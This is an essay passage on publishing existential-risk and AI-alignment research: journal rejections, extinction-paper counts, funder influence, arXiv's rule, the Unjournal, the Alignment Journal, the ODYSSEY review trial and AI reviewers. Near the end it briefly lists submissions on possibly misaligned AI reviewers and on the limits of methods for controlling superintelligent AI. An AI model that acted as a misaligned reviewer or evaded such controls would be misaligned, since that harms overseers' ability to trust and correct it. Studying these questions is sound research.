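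The objection about definitions is partly fair, since a referee can reasonably ask what "alignment" means in an economic model, but not for a working recipe for achieving it. The objection about permanence concerns only method and is easy to address. Growiec and Prettner could add a chance *r* that people regain control, which multiplies p(doom) by 1 − *r*. Instead of joking, Growiec could have replied that even if people regained control half the time, the risk would only halve, which by his own argument would still justify more spending.

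The paper has since come out. Growiec lists it as an open-access article in volume 163 of *Economic Modelling* (2026), and Growiec and Prettner (2026) posted the replication files for its calculations on 29 May 2026, more than 14 months after the preprint. If each submission went to a different journal, at least nine considered it. The case shows that a theoretical paper on AI and extinction can be slow and discouraging to publish, but that a persistent author can get one published.

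### How closed are the journals?

Growiec thinks the problem goes beyond one paper. He believes journals prefer empirical studies, and that this preference suits AI poorly because data on it go out of date so quickly. He writes that economists may only begin to understand the effects of GPT-3 when people are already using GPT-5. He also suspects that editors find extinction frightening and see nothing to gain from publishing predictions of it, since nobody would be left to credit the predictions if they came true. He offers no evidence of the editors' motives, and journals' ordinary selectivity could explain much of what happened to him.

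His complaint has several exceptions. His own *Existential risk from transformative AI* (Growiec 2024) appeared in *Technological and Economic Development of Economy* a year before he and Prettner received their rejections. Charles Jones of Stanford published "The AI Dilemma: Growth versus Existential Risk" in *American Economic Review: Insights*, a leading journal, in 2024. Growiec attributes that to Jones's reputation, which is plausible given how differently reviewers treated the Nobel laureate and the novice in the experiment by Huber and colleagues. Growiec also mentions a volume from the National Bureau of Economic Research, an American research organisation, whose editors invited the contributors. He still lists his follow-up with Prettner, *The Paradox of Doom* (2025), as a working paper.

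One reader replied that, after many rejections, he had got about ten papers on transformative AI through peer review. He added that work on surviving a nuclear winter is even harder to publish. If he is right, the speculative nature of AI scenarios cannot be the only obstacle, because nuclear war has already happened on a small scale and climate scientists can model the smoke. Perhaps few disciplines see surviving a global disaster as their subject. Another reader suspected that editors avoid topics awkward for powerful interests, but gave no example from AI.

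Growiec still prefers peer review. When another reader asked whether any evidence could change his mind, he answered that he knew of only two alternatives, both worse: posting papers online without review, and publishing in edited books, where the authors often choose the reviewers.

### Counting papers on human extinction

In August 2012 Bostrom searched Scopus for four phrases and found fewer papers for "human extinction" than for "dung beetle", "star trek" or "zinc oxalate". He charted the results to show how little academic attention extinction had received compared with less important topics.

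The chart is a crude measure because a study of asteroid impacts or nuclear winter need not contain the words "human extinction", whereas a study of dung beetles has to name them. Scopus also leaves out most institute reports. *Are there more papers on dung beetles than human extinction*, an EA Forum post from February 2019, repeated the comparison using Google Scholar, which covers more kinds of documents, and counted results since 2018.

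| Search terms | Results |
|---|---|
| "Dung beetle" or "dung beetles" | 1,830 |
| "Human extinction" | 449 |
| The same, or "existential risk" or "global catastrophic risk" | 940 |
| The same, or asteroid detection, supervolcanoes or harmful gamma-ray bursts | 1,180 |

Adding two phrases to the search for existential risk cut the beetles' lead from about four to one to less than two to one. When the contributor excluded entries that Google Scholar lists only because other papers cite them, the beetle count dropped to 1,080, and the longest search for existential risk returned more results. But a check of some of the results found many that had nothing to do with the subject, such as physics papers brought in by the gamma-ray terms.

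The contributor inferred that it is probably easier to publish on the biology of beetles than on human extinction. Counts of published papers cannot establish that, because they leave out rejections. *The Economics of p(doom)* counts as one paper, even though the first journal it was submitted to did not accept it. It is at least as likely, as the contributor also suggested, that few people try to publish on extinction because few courses teach the subject and it has few reliable methods.

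More recent counts cover AI more thoroughly than the other risks. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found very little about extinction in their 2025 review of AI safety, though the databases they searched missed much of the work. Neither their review nor Bostrom's chart shows how much work journals rejected.

### What funders and forum readers select

Researchers who avoid journals avoid their scope rules, though arXiv's computer-science section now accepts position papers only after peer review. They still need an income and readers. Most independent AI-safety organisations depend on a few donors who share a worry about transformative AI. Government agencies show little interest in alignment research, according to Transformer, so an applicant whom these donors reject has few other places to go, whereas an academic economist rejected by one journal can try eight more.

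The donors' priorities also affect which risks get studied. According to a count in *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2021), Open Philanthropy had given $196 million for work on potential risks from AI by December 2021, $99 million for biosecurity and $37 million for other work on global catastrophes. AI received 59% of the total, although some of those grants had nothing to do with existential risk. People choosing careers could see from these grants where the jobs would be.

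Donors can also influence which methods researchers use. Dan Hendrycks of CAIS called the recent enthusiasm for mechanistic interpretability "misguided" and blamed the views of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. In a 2024 paper quoted by Transformer, Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe joked about why academics had joined in: "Students need advisors. Funders need grant recipients. There is free pizza." Google DeepMind has since pulled back from some of its interpretability work, which might mean the enthusiasm was a mistake, or only that the company decided its staff would be more useful elsewhere.

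Transformer also describes close ties among people in the field. Paul Christiano, who founded the organisation from which METR grew, is married to a senior AI adviser at Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), and METR has hired people from that foundation and from AI companies. Such ties, which are also common in academic fields, speed up collaboration. They also mean that the people who fund a project, carry it out and comment on the draft may all have learned the subject from one another. But Coefficient Giving, a funder at the centre of this network, does sometimes pay for criticism of it, as it does by funding Transformer.

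Forum readers select posts by voting, and members with high vote weights decide how many people see each one. Writers who start from premises most members accept can go straight to their argument, while those who reject these premises have to defend that choice first. Company staff face a stricter filter. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that the company's pre-release review of papers affected which projects people would take on, since nobody wants to spend months on work they expect the company to block.

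Readers in a closed circle may also not know that someone outside it has already solved a problem. Language-processing researchers complain that newcomers to interpretability rediscover known methods, though Transformer does not measure how often this happens. Outside specialists who reviewed MIRI's forecasting paper and the paper on functional decision theory found earlier work that had been overlooked.

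Peer reviewers catch duplicated work only if they know the field where it was first done. In 1994 the medical journal *Diabetes Care* published a researcher's supposedly new method for finding the area under a curve, which was the trapezoidal rule taught in calculus. Existential-risk research draws on so many subjects that a journal's two reviewers could easily miss a similar duplication.

### Cremer and Kemp on the field's premises

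Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp were working in the field, at FHI and CSER respectively, when they posted their critique, *Democratising Risk*, online in December 2021. They argue that existential-risk research grew out of a "techno-utopian approach" that combines transhumanism, which values the chance to move beyond present human biology; total utilitarianism, which aims for the largest possible sum of well-being; and strong longtermism.

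Cremer and Kemp say these beliefs are built into the field's definitions. Bostrom's definition of existential risk includes a permanent failure to reach advanced technology, so if humanity lived fairly and sustainably for a billion years without much technological progress, that would count as an existential catastrophe, as extinction in a nuclear war would. Cremer and Kemp doubt that many people would agree. In one survey they cite, only 23.6% of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the broader family of theories that includes utilitarianism.

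Cremer and Kemp think that looking for a single hazard that could kill everyone distorts the choice of topics, because researchers will favour hazards for which somebody can tell a complete story. AI fits this better than climate change, although scientists have far more data on the climate. Cremer and Kemp warn that such a field "will end up writing science fiction", and note that some of the texts that dismissed climate change as an existential risk, including a Google Doc, had not been peer reviewed. They would rather ask how much each process adds to the overall likelihood of extinction, including by weakening societies that then face another shock.

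Bostrom had feared the opposite, that familiar methods would draw researchers towards minor risks. Both concerns could be right, because university departments reward work that their discipline knows how to assess, while donors worried about extinction reward work on whatever seems most likely to cause it. Cremer and Kemp's argument does not show that AI deserves less attention, since a risk can be large even when there is little data on it.

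To show how dominant the approach is, they compare citations. In May 2021, Google Scholar listed 1,046 citations for Bostrom's 2002 and 2013 papers combined, and 24 for a 2018 paper by Liu and colleagues that offered an alternative framework. They call the comparison imperfect, and the age of the papers explains much of the gap. Bostrom's two had been out for a combined 27 years and Liu's for three, so the rates were about 39 and 8 citations per paper per year, a ratio of about 5 to 1 rather than 44 to 1.

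In an EA Forum post published alongside the preprint, Cremer and Kemp described how colleagues had reacted to drafts. Many had engaged generously and improved the argument. Others had said that the field was already diverse and open to criticism and had no dominant techno-utopian approach, and some of them then tried to stop the publication. Cremer and Kemp wrote that the main reason was fear of offending funders, but that they did not know whether the fear was justified.

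They named nobody, so outsiders cannot check their account, and the people involved may remember events differently. Their worry was at least understandable, because both authors' institutes had received money or support from wealthy donors sympathetic to the ideas they were criticising. Nobody managed to prevent publication, and *Democratising Risk* (2024) later became a chapter in a collection from Open Book Publishers, an academic press. But a researcher who gave in to similar pressure would have published neither the criticism nor a complaint about the pressure.

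Some forum readers have been receptive to Cremer since then. When Milan Griffes posted a link to her later magazine article about effective altruism, *How effective altruists ignored risk* (Griffes 2023), one commenter found "some very legitimate concerns" in it and hoped she would keep talking to the community. The comment had a score of 21 and the post 23. Another reader thought the article's reasoning was poor. So the forum does give critics a hearing, but being popular there doesn't mean a critic will get funding.

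### The same questions under both filters

Extinction scenarios are much easier to publish independently. Kokotajlo and his co-authors could publish *AI 2027* as a month-by-month story, whereas Growiec and Prettner had to turn their scenario into an economic model and still had to try at least nine journals. Journals do publish on extinction when the format suits them. Cambridge University Press published *Extinction of the human species* (2025), a review of what could cause extinction and how likely it is. A review summarises risks that other people have proposed, so its author does not need to persuade referees that a new scenario is plausible. The independent route has less of an advantage for scenarios that don't involve AI, because fewer donors and readers are looking for them.

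Journals can be a good place to criticise the field's premises, because a philosophy referee usually has no stake in the field's funding and often does not know who wrote the paper. David Thorstad's "High Risk, Low Reward", published in *Philosophy & Public Affairs* in 2023, argues that some of the assumptions behind the case for reducing existential risk actually weaken it. But journals mainly publish criticism of ideas that their own readers care about. MacAskill posted his critique of functional decision theory on a forum, where people took the theory seriously. Forums are therefore a sensible place to criticise ideas that started there, provided the critic does not depend on the readers' goodwill.

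Small empirical studies fit forums best. No journal would have wanted the dung-beetle recount, which was a few searches by someone who admitted to not bothering to register for Scopus, but it corrected the impression left by a much-quoted chart. Forums also suit results that disappoint the researchers. In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team posted on the Alignment Forum that sparse autoencoders, a popular tool for breaking a model's internal activity into understandable parts, had done worse than a simpler method at detecting harmful requests, and that the team would give the tool lower priority. An academic group with the same result might well have left it unpublished, as many of the social scientists in Franco and colleagues' study did, and other groups would have repeated the work.

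## Attempts to combine expert review with speed

A forum post like Google DeepMind's can reach specialists the day researchers finish it, but academics find such posts awkward to cite, and nobody has a duty to check them. Several groups have tried to add expert review without losing that speed. Most start with papers that are already online.

### Preprints and arXiv's 2025 rule

LessWrong members sometimes advise each other to rewrite good posts as papers and put them on arXiv. This takes a modest amount of time and makes the work easier to cite and to find through Google Scholar, but it doesn't get the work reviewed by experts. Newcomers usually need an endorsement from someone who already publishes on arXiv in the same field, so an independent researcher with no contacts in that field may have to ask strangers for one.

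In October 2025 arXiv's computer-science section began requiring proof that review articles and position papers, which argue for a view, had already been accepted by a journal or conference after peer review. Acceptance at a workshop generally does not count. The moderators explained that language models had made these papers quick to produce and that the section was receiving hundreds of review articles a month. They added that it had never officially accepted either type and had only let good ones in at its discretion.

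Many arguments about existential risk from AI appear in position papers. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which mostly sets out research questions, went onto arXiv in 2016 without peer review. Under arXiv's present rule, Amodei and his colleagues might have had to get it accepted at a conference first. The rule could also delay papers by critics, such as *Lessons from a Chimp*, which challenged research on scheming and came out a few months before the change.

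The rule's effect depends on which papers moderators count as research. An author who adds a formal model or an experiment to an argument can call the result a research paper. The rule covers only computer science, so an economist can still post a model of AI and extinction in the economics section. Philosophers can use PhilArchive, though few machine-learning researchers look there. ICML and NeurIPS now have tracks for position papers, but going through one before posting takes months, a delay that preprints normally avoid.

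### Public evaluation without a journal

The Unjournal, founded by the economist David Reinstein, adds expert review to papers already online. Its managers choose papers, pay specialists to evaluate them, and publish the evaluations and ratings. It received $565,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund in 2023, according to the EA Forum's entry on the organisation. The Unjournal stresses that it is not a journal and does not accept or reject papers, so an author can still submit the same work to a journal.

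Authors get detailed comments, a public rating and the chance to reply, but not a CV line that a hiring committee would recognise. The arrangement resembles the reviews that Open Philanthropy commissioned, except that the organisation choosing the reviewers did not write the work and does not have to decide whether to fund it.

The Unjournal focuses on quantitative research in economics, policy and social science that could help people decide which global problems to work on. Some of this research concerns existential risk. The first paper the Unjournal evaluated was on resilient foods, which people could still produce if a nuclear winter or a similar disaster ruined normal harvests. One EA Forum reader gathered that the Unjournal wanted work at least as rigorous as an economics working paper. That standard would exclude many reports by small organisations, which have the least access to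 expert review.

The Unjournal's staff have considered moving further into AI. Its *Team Discussion* (April 2026) asked members whether to start a faster and lighter track for AI governance, and whether to evaluate more technical safety research without duplicating the work of a planned alignment journal. It also asked whether to evaluate an October 2025 post by Toby Ord on reinforcement learning, which trains AI models by rewarding good results. Ord had inferred from company charts that had some of their figures removed that the method was close to its effective limit. A themed week on the EA Forum in February had brought the post more readers. Any evaluation would therefore have come at least six months after publication and two months after the themed week, and paying reviewers could not have shortened the time spent deciding whether to review the post.

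Reinstein is also working on a tool that collects statements from EA Forum and LessWrong posts about what would change the author's mind. If it works, evaluators could focus on the claims that matter most to a conclusion instead of assessing every post in full.

### Shimi's proposal for an alignment journal

For years, forum users had discussed starting their own journal. *Idea*, a short proposal for an open-access AI safety journal, also listed reasons against starting one: plenty of journals existed, preprints were good enough, and reviewing and editing would take up researchers' time. It suggested that a regularly published list of reviewed preprints would provide most of a journal's value.

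In January 2021 the alignment researcher Adam Shimi argued in *The Case for a Journal of AI Alignment* that a paper at a large conference would get useful reviews, but probably not from people thinking about alignment. He added that work such as MIRI's paper on logical induction was hard to place at conferences, and might get no thorough reading on arXiv or the Alignment Forum. He proposed a journal with editors from each of the main research groups and at least one reviewer per paper from a different part of the field. Authors would explain why their work helped to align AI and separately assess whether publishing it could be dangerous. The journal would publish reviews under the reviewers' names, because Shimi thought anonymity was impossible in such a small field.

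He had expected the complaint that reviewing would take time from research, and replied that reviewing was part of belonging to a research community. Several commenters raised other problems. One wrote that preprints and conferences already let people build on each other's work faster than a journal could, and that a specialist journal might isolate safety researchers from the rest of machine learning. Another had found peer review in physics to be mostly a way of controlling status, and said the only useful comment had been about a typo in an equation, but later softened this view after hearing that review works well in some fields. A third had heard safety researchers assume that papers in an existing journal on artificial general intelligence were probably not worth reading.

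The most careful objection was about timing. A journal mainly certifies quality, this commenter argued, so one without prestige has nothing to give its authors and may even embarrass them. NeurIPS and similar conferences were becoming friendlier to safety papers every year. The commenter would reconsider when most of the following were true:

- The field was publishing three to ten times as many papers a year as researchers on causal inference were in 2021.
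- About three tenured professors at top-ten universities who were strongly committed to alignment wanted to edit the journal, along with about three others who had some 10,000 citations each.
- Leading AI venues were turning away more than 20 excellent papers a year. The commenter put the figure in 2021 at about two.
- There was more than a 20% chance that somebody else would start a worse journal within three years.

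Another commenter doubted that waiting would ever help. The commenter argued that researchers worried about existential risk often pick a subject because universities neglect it and move on once it becomes respectable, so a journal would always be trying to lend prestige to topics that had none. This seems too pessimistic, since mechanistic interpretability has become fashionable in universities and safety researchers have not abandoned it.

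### The Alignment Journal

Jess Riedel and Dan MacKinlay announced the *Alignment Journal* in early 2026. They hope to match the prestige of machine-learning conferences and the speed of online reports, and to review as thoroughly as a good traditional journal. They preferred a journal to a conference because a journal can take submissions all year and its editors can recruit reviewers from neighbouring subjects instead of relying on people who submitted papers.

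Every paper must already be online as a preprint under its authors' names, so other specialists can read it before peer review is finished. The editors accept preprints from five repositories, including arXiv and the philosophy repository PhilPapers, which runs PhilArchive. They make exceptions for types of paper that the usual repository for the field will not accept. Otherwise, a computer science position paper could be stuck, because arXiv would require peer review first and the journal would require a preprint first.

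Editors announce the papers that survive desk rejection, and any researcher can volunteer to review one. Reviewers know who wrote the paper but remain anonymous to the authors. The founders thought it hopeless to hide authors' names once papers are online. They are probably right, but little-known authors then lose the protection of anonymity.

When the editors accept a paper, one reviewer writes a public "reviewer abstract" (now called a review summary) of up to a few paragraphs. It explains the paper's contribution and weaknesses, how it relates to earlier work and who should read it. Authors can ask for changes and may withdraw the paper if they cannot agree with the reviewer, which gives them some power to soften the text. Even so, a reader would learn much more from it than from an acceptance alone.

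Under the founders' plan, the journal normally publishes reviewers' names after an acceptance and keeps them secret after a rejection. Reviewers may therefore be embarrassed in public for supporting a weak paper but not for opposing a good one, which could make them too cautious about unusual work. As a partial remedy, authors may publish the review exchange after a rejection if they think it was unfair.

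The journal counts as the final place of publication, so authors cannot publish the same work in another journal or at a conference. They may submit a substantial extension of an earlier conference paper, but adding omitted proofs is not enough. An established professor gives up little under these terms, but a doctoral student with a strong theorem would give up a possible NeurIPS acceptance, which future employers already understand, for a journal most of them have never heard of.

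### What reviewers would earn

The founders proposed paying reviewers roughly $500 to $2,000 each. Their opening schedule gave $100 plus $20 a page, doubled for an excellent review, with $100 for each week before a four-week deadline and $300 for writing the reviewer abstract. For a 20-page paper, it works out like this:

| | Standard review, one week early | Excellent review, two weeks early, with the abstract |
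|---|---|---|
| Base pay ($100 + 20 × $20) | $500 | $500 |
| Doubling for excellence | – | $500 |
| Speed bonus | $100 | $200 |
| Reviewer abstract | – | $300 |
| Total | $600 | $1,500 |

Two standard reviewers and one excellent one would cost $2,700, close to the founders' target of about $3,000 a paper. The founders estimate that a typical American research paper costs $50,000 to $200,000 to produce, so spending $3,000 on review would add 1.5% to 6%.

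The payment schedule rewards care more than speed, at least for long papers. On a 20-page paper, an excellent rating is worth $500, and a reviewer who needs an extra week to earn it loses only $100. On a five-page paper, the rating is worth $200, which is what a reviewer would lose by taking two extra weeks.

Payment may not attract every reviewer the editors want. The founders note that staff at some government bodies, including the UK's AI Security Institute, and many foreign students cannot accept the money. They could have it donated to a charity, but that is a weaker incentive. The founders also worry that editors will favour friends when deciding which reviews are excellent, and that reviewers will feel praise earns more than criticism. They have said they will change the scheme or drop it if it works badly.

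### The ODYSSEY trial

The same circle had tried a simpler version for the proceedings of ODYSSEY, a 2025 alignment conference in the ILIAD series. Reviewers were to get $200 for a useful review, another $200 if it was excellent, and $100 for the abstract. A paper cost about $850, based on an average of 2.5 reviews at about $300 each plus one abstract.

Reviewers delivered their first reports promptly but were slower to answer the authors afterwards. The organisers suspected that payment should cover the whole conversation, but they could not separate the effect of money from that of the conference deadlines, and they had no group of unpaid reviewers for comparison. They described the trial before they had paid anybody or asked the participants what they thought, so it is mainly evidence that specialists will agree to such terms.

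It also produced reviewer abstracts, which are more convincing than the timing data. Abram Demski's paper at ODYSSEY concerned updateless decision theory, which is related to functional decision theory, the subject of the paper Wolfgang Schwarz refereed. Daniel Herrmann reviewed Demski's paper and signed an abstract that explained its two main results. He also wrote that the theorems rest on strong assumptions, that readers hoping for new mathematics may be disappointed, and that the framework suits updateless theories better than their rivals. Schwarz's comparable criticism became public only because he posted his report on his blog. The organisers had expected authors to resist such open criticism but met very little conflict.

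### The topics it leaves out

The editors of the *Alignment Journal* want claims that would still matter even if any particular model, dataset or benchmark disappeared, such as a theorem, a proof that some method cannot work, or "a conceptual argument precise enough to be wrong". They welcome decision theory, moral philosophy and negative results, as well as rigorous experiments on misalignment in the newest models.

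They decline evaluations of what a model can do, or tends to do, that make no theoretical advance. They also decline benchmark papers, most interpretability findings without a formal claim, and position essays without a strong technical or conceptual contribution. For now they are unlikely to review work on governance, ethics or AI's effects on society. The founders wanted an expert editor for each subject they accept, and feared that a new journal would seem to lack rigor if it took on less technical fields too soon.

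Several works described earlier would probably fit. MIRI's logical induction paper is the kind of work Shimi had in mind. Editors who know the subject might judge *Functional Decision Theory* more fairly, though its lack of a rule for impossible suppositions would still be a problem. METR's time-horizon paper would probably not qualify, since it measures particular models, but NeurIPS has already accepted it. Machine-learning conferences are open to most evaluations, so evaluation researchers lose little by not qualifying.

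Authors in other fields have fewer alternatives. Growiec and Prettner's economic model of extinction is outside the journal's scope, but the Unjournal could evaluate it. A GovAI report on how governments should license advanced AI fits neither venue well unless it contains quantitative analysis. The decision on a long argument like Carlsmith's, which is precise but mostly informal, depends on whether editors see it as a conceptual contribution or a position essay. Neither the journal nor the Unjournal is likely to take a scenario like *AI 2027*.

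The largest gap is in research outside AI. A paper comparing engineered pandemics with nuclear war does not fit the scope of an alignment journal, and the Unjournal will evaluate it only if it resembles economics or policy research. Otherwise, the author can submit it to a general journal on risk or futures, or publish it as a report without outside review.

### Machines as reviewers

Software can now produce a review within hours. For its 2026 conference, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence gave each of 22,977 submissions one clearly labelled AI review with no score or recommendation. Each review cost less than a dollar and was ready within a day. In 5,834 survey responses, people rated the AI reviews above human ones on six of nine measures of quality. About 47% of reviewers said the AI had identified problems humans would struggle to find, and 49% said it had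 missed things a human would catch. Only 14% said it had changed their assessment.

A stronger claim comes from Gary King and Steven Worthington at Harvard, who run rapidPeer, a service that pays specialists to review drafts before submission. Inside Higher Ed's *AI Article Review “Better Than Humans at Their Best”* (2026) reports that they had Anthropic's Claude Opus write a matching review for each of 134 human reviews of 124 papers. A second AI model preferred the AI review every time. Three former journal editors ranked ten of the pairs and preferred the AI review in 87% of cases. If every editor ranked all ten, that is 26 of 30 judgements, which is a small sample. King and Worthington had hoped to justify human reviewers and their own service, so the result is at least not self-serving.

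The editors judged which review was better written and argued. That is easier than establishing which was right. The political scientist Musgrave, in *The Machine Starts*, found the paper provocative but thought it did not substantiate its main claims. He also gave it to a newer version of Claude, which was critical as well. He reports a worry among critics that whoever writes the prompt could entrench today's dominant views. King and Worthington accept part of this worry, citing evidence that AI leans towards conventional ideas.

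At the 2026 conference, the AI reviews reportedly did best at finding technical errors and were weak at judging whether a paper was new or important. An AI reviewer might well have found the gaps in the proof in MIRI's asymptotic convergence paper, but it would be less useful for deciding whether an unfamiliar argument about extinction deserves attention. The *Alignment Journal*'s founders plan to use AI to look for checkable mistakes in new submissions, and to show reviewers an AI report only after they have submitted their own, so that it does not influence them.

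### The first submissions

*The Alignment Journal* invited selected authors first, then opened to everyone on 22 October 2026 (MacKinlay, Murfet and colleagues, 2026). At that point its website listed four manuscripts under review and no published articles. Three were theoretical, on approval by possibly misaligned AI reviewers, what happens when an AI optimises an imperfect version of human values, and whether capable agents must contain a model of the world. The fourth was a review of the limitations of methods for controlling superintelligent AI, and arXiv's computer-science section no longer accepts review articles without peer review. The four papers had three of the nine reviewers they needed. The site had only just opened to the public, so this does not show that payment fails to attract reviewers, but finding them is already the slow step.

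Eight senior editors make the scholarly decisions. They include Dylan Hadfield-Menell of MIT, Benjamin Van Roy of Stanford (who also leads a team at Google DeepMind), and Vanessa Kosoy, a former MIRI research associate. Seven advisers, including Paul Christiano and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, give general guidance but do not normally handle papers. The board nearly meets the cautious 2021 commenter's request for senior academics. It is harder to tell whether leading venues now reject more than 20 excellent alignment papers a year, because nobody appears to have counted them.

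The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which pools money from several donors, paid for the first year. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which also backed the Unjournal, added support, and NTT Research contributed in kind. The parent organisation, Principles of Intelligence, runs the PIBBSS fellowship. When a reader asked about taking money from AI companies, one of the organisers thought the risk of bias outweighed the benefit. But Van Roy and three of the advisers work for Google DeepMind or OpenAI, so the editors will need clear rules for papers from those companies.

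The alignment journal's founders have promised to publish turnaround times, reviewers' workloads and authors' satisfaction, and to continue only if the community thinks the journal is useful. Turnaround is the easiest to judge. They hope eventually to publish papers about a month after submission, compared with roughly four months for a NeurIPS decision, though they expect to be slower at first. Authors' satisfaction is a poor measure because authors tend to like the journal that accepted them. The community's opinion is also a weak test, because most of the people consulted will already have wanted an alignment journal.

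Submissions from authors who could have published elsewhere would be better evidence. If researchers send papers to the journal that NeurIPS would have accepted, they must value its reviewers or its readers. If it mostly receives papers that conferences have rejected, it risks getting the same reputation among safety researchers as the journal on artificial general intelligence, however good its reviews are. Citations from mathematicians, philosophers and computer scientists outside the alignment community would show that it had reached other disciplines, but these will take several years to accumulate.
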